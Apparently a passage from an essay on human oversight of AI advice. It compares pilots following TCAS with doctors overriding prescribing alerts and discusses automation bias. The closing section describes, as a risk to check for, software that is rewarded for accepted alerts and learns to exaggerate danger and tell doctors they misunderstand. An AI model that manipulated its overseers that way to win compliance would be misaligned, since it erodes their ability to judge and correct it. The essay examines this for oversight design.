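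Each of those pilots had misunderstood, but when many trained people misread the same phrase in the same way, the problem is probably the phrase. Developers could look for this pattern when an AI system says its overseers have misunderstood. If it keeps saying so to different overseers about the same sentence, someone should rewrite the sentence.

The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied similar misunderstandings in the 1990s among airline pilots who used computers to manage their flights. The computers had many modes, and the same action could have different results depending on which one was active. The aircraft sometimes did something pilots hadn't expected and couldn't explain, which Sarter and Woods called an automation surprise. Even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the modes, which they often didn't know about until an unusual situation revealed them.

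A crash near Strasbourg in 1992 shows how serious such confusion can be. An Airbus A320 hit a mountain, killing 87 people. The crew could set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display. In one mode, "3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees. In the other, it meant 3,300 feet per minute, which was about four times as steep. Investigators thought the crew might well have entered an angle while the computer was in vertical-speed mode.

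Such a crew may understand flying well and be mistaken only about what the machine is doing. Sarter and Woods attributed much of this confusion to machines that gave too little sign of what they were doing. An overseer baffled by an AI agent's behavior can therefore ask what goal and instructions it is working from before deciding whether she or the agent is confused.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

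Doctors overrule machines far more often than pilots do. When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software checks it against rules and may warn that the dose is too high, the patient is allergic, or the drug interacts with another one. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts.

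The studies also had experts judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and the overall share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts, at least 63.4% of overrides were appropriate in every study that judged them. For drug interaction alerts, the share ranged from 0% to 95%. So you can infer little about whether a doctor was right to override an alert unless you know what kind of alert it was and which hospital it came from.

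*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software sorted interactions by danger. If an interaction was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before proceeding. If it was likely to cause serious injury, she could override the alert by giving a reason. The least serious alerts didn't interrupt her.

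Over three years, prescribers overrode about 60% of the alerts in the middle group, even though the hospitals had already removed many false alarms. The researchers reviewed 496 of these overrides and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate.

Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so this figure doesn't describe doctors in general. Prescribers who override less may choose more carefully. The researchers also didn't review the alerts that prescribers accepted, so nobody knows how many of those were wrong. They judged the overrides mainly from the drugs and the patients' records, and didn't measure how many patients came to harm.

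In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but according to the records did so in only 43. An overseer who rejects a system's warning because she plans to watch for trouble has a good reason only if she follows through.

The most lopsided results come from an emergency department in Seoul. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. They judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

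That sounds like excellent judgment, but a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 92.7% of the time. It is more revealing to look at the two kinds of alert separately:

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 relevant alerts | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| 354 irrelevant alerts | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors handled nearly all the irrelevant alerts well, but they dismissed more than half of the relevant ones. An overseer of a system that is usually wrong could likewise have a good overall record and still miss most of the cases in which the system is right. To find out whether she is missing them, she has to count those cases separately.

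Park and colleagues chose the alerts from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of irrelevant alerts is probably higher than usual. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing the cases, especially about whether the doctors had responded well.

### Why the same rule doesn't suit both

Pilots should nearly always follow TCAS, while doctors are often right to overrule their software. One reason is that TCAS rarely interrupts. In Drozdowski and Michalski's data, an aircraft received an advisory about once every 6,567 flight hours, or once every eight years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. In the Seoul emergency department, the software issued an alert for more than one in ten medication orders. People who see dozens of useless warnings start to dismiss them without reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

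TCAS also raises false alarms, since many of its "level off" advisories go to crews who were about to level off anyway. Crews usually lose little by following a false alarm but may hit another aircraft if they ignore a real one, so it makes sense to comply even when a collision is unlikely. A doctor who obeys a false alarm, however, may deprive a patient of the best drug.

The doctor also usually has more time and more relevant knowledge. She can open the patient's record, call a pharmacist or order a blood test. She may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years, which the software's rules might not account for. Pilots have private information too, such as an engine problem, but the rule's exceptions cover most of what could matter.

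When two aircraft receive advisories, each advisory is chosen on the assumption that the other crew will follow theirs. A pilot who doesn't comply can therefore make the other crew's otherwise safe maneuver dangerous, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert doesn't make anyone else's alert wrong.

Finally, engineers and investigators have studied TCAS for decades and corrected its faults. For example, if one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, two aircraft could end up climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other, and one version of TCAS could then fail to reverse its advisory. The next version fixed this. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* warns that pilots and controllers sometimes judge an advisory's usefulness from their own perspective, when a full assessment also needs the aircraft's recordings and the radar data. Estimates of how often overseers are right to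 reject an AI system's advice likewise shouldn't rely only on the overseers' memories.

Most overseers of AI systems are in a position closer to the doctor's than the pilot's. They have time to check, they know things the system doesn't, and nobody has measured how often the system's claims about their understanding are right. A rule like the pilots' might suit a system that has a long record on one narrow kind of decision and must act within seconds. Even then, people should write down the exceptions to the rule before the first emergency, as aviation did.

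The Harvard-affiliated practices also show that an organization doesn't need one rule for everything. Their software blocked a prescription only when the drug interaction could be fatal, let the doctor decide when the danger was less serious, and didn't interrupt her when it was minor. Developers could similarly let a system stop its overseer in a few well-tested cases and only advise her in the rest.

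### Accepting what the machine gets wrong

People also accept advice they should reject, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that flagged events and gave directions, and was usually right. When it failed to flag an event, these students missed the event more often than students who had no computer. They also often followed its mistaken directions, even though the instruments showed it was wrong and the researchers had told them the instruments were fully reliable.

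Doctors make similar mistakes with AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms to assess, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were much less likely to assess a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The effect was smaller for the most experienced radiologists, but still large.

The evidence on automation bias is consistent with the evidence on alerts because the machines were different. The students' computer was usually right, while most of the alerts in Seoul were irrelevant. People can learn to accept advice from the first kind of machine and dismiss advice from the second without getting better at telling either machine's good advice from its bad advice.

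This makes it risky to correct one error by pushing people toward the other. Telling the doctors in Seoul to take alerts more seriously might have led them to heed some of the 15 relevant alerts they wrongly dismissed, but also to follow more of the 354 irrelevant ones. Removing irrelevant alerts first would be safer, because doctors who then paid more attention to alerts would usually be right to do so.

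### Machines that don't argue

TCAS and prescribing software make mistakes, but neither adapts its wording to persuade the user. Engineers wrote the phrases TCAS uses in advance, and it selects among them by calculating where the aircraft are going. If a pilot ignores "Climb", TCAS may call for a faster climb because the other aircraft is now closer. It doesn't flatter the pilot, tell him that he doesn't understand the geometry, or learn from thousands of flights which phrase pilots are most likely to obey. An airline can therefore expect the advisories to stay about as reliable from month to month, as long as the software and the traffic stay the same.

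Suppose a vendor began rewarding its prescribing software for every alert that doctors accept. The software might learn to label more drug interactions life-threatening, or to add that doctors who override this alert often misunderstand the drug. Doctors might then override 50% of alerts instead of 90%, even if the software had become no better at recognizing dangerous prescriptions. To find out, the hospital would have to review patients' records, as Park and colleagues did, and check whether the additional alerts that doctors accepted were right.
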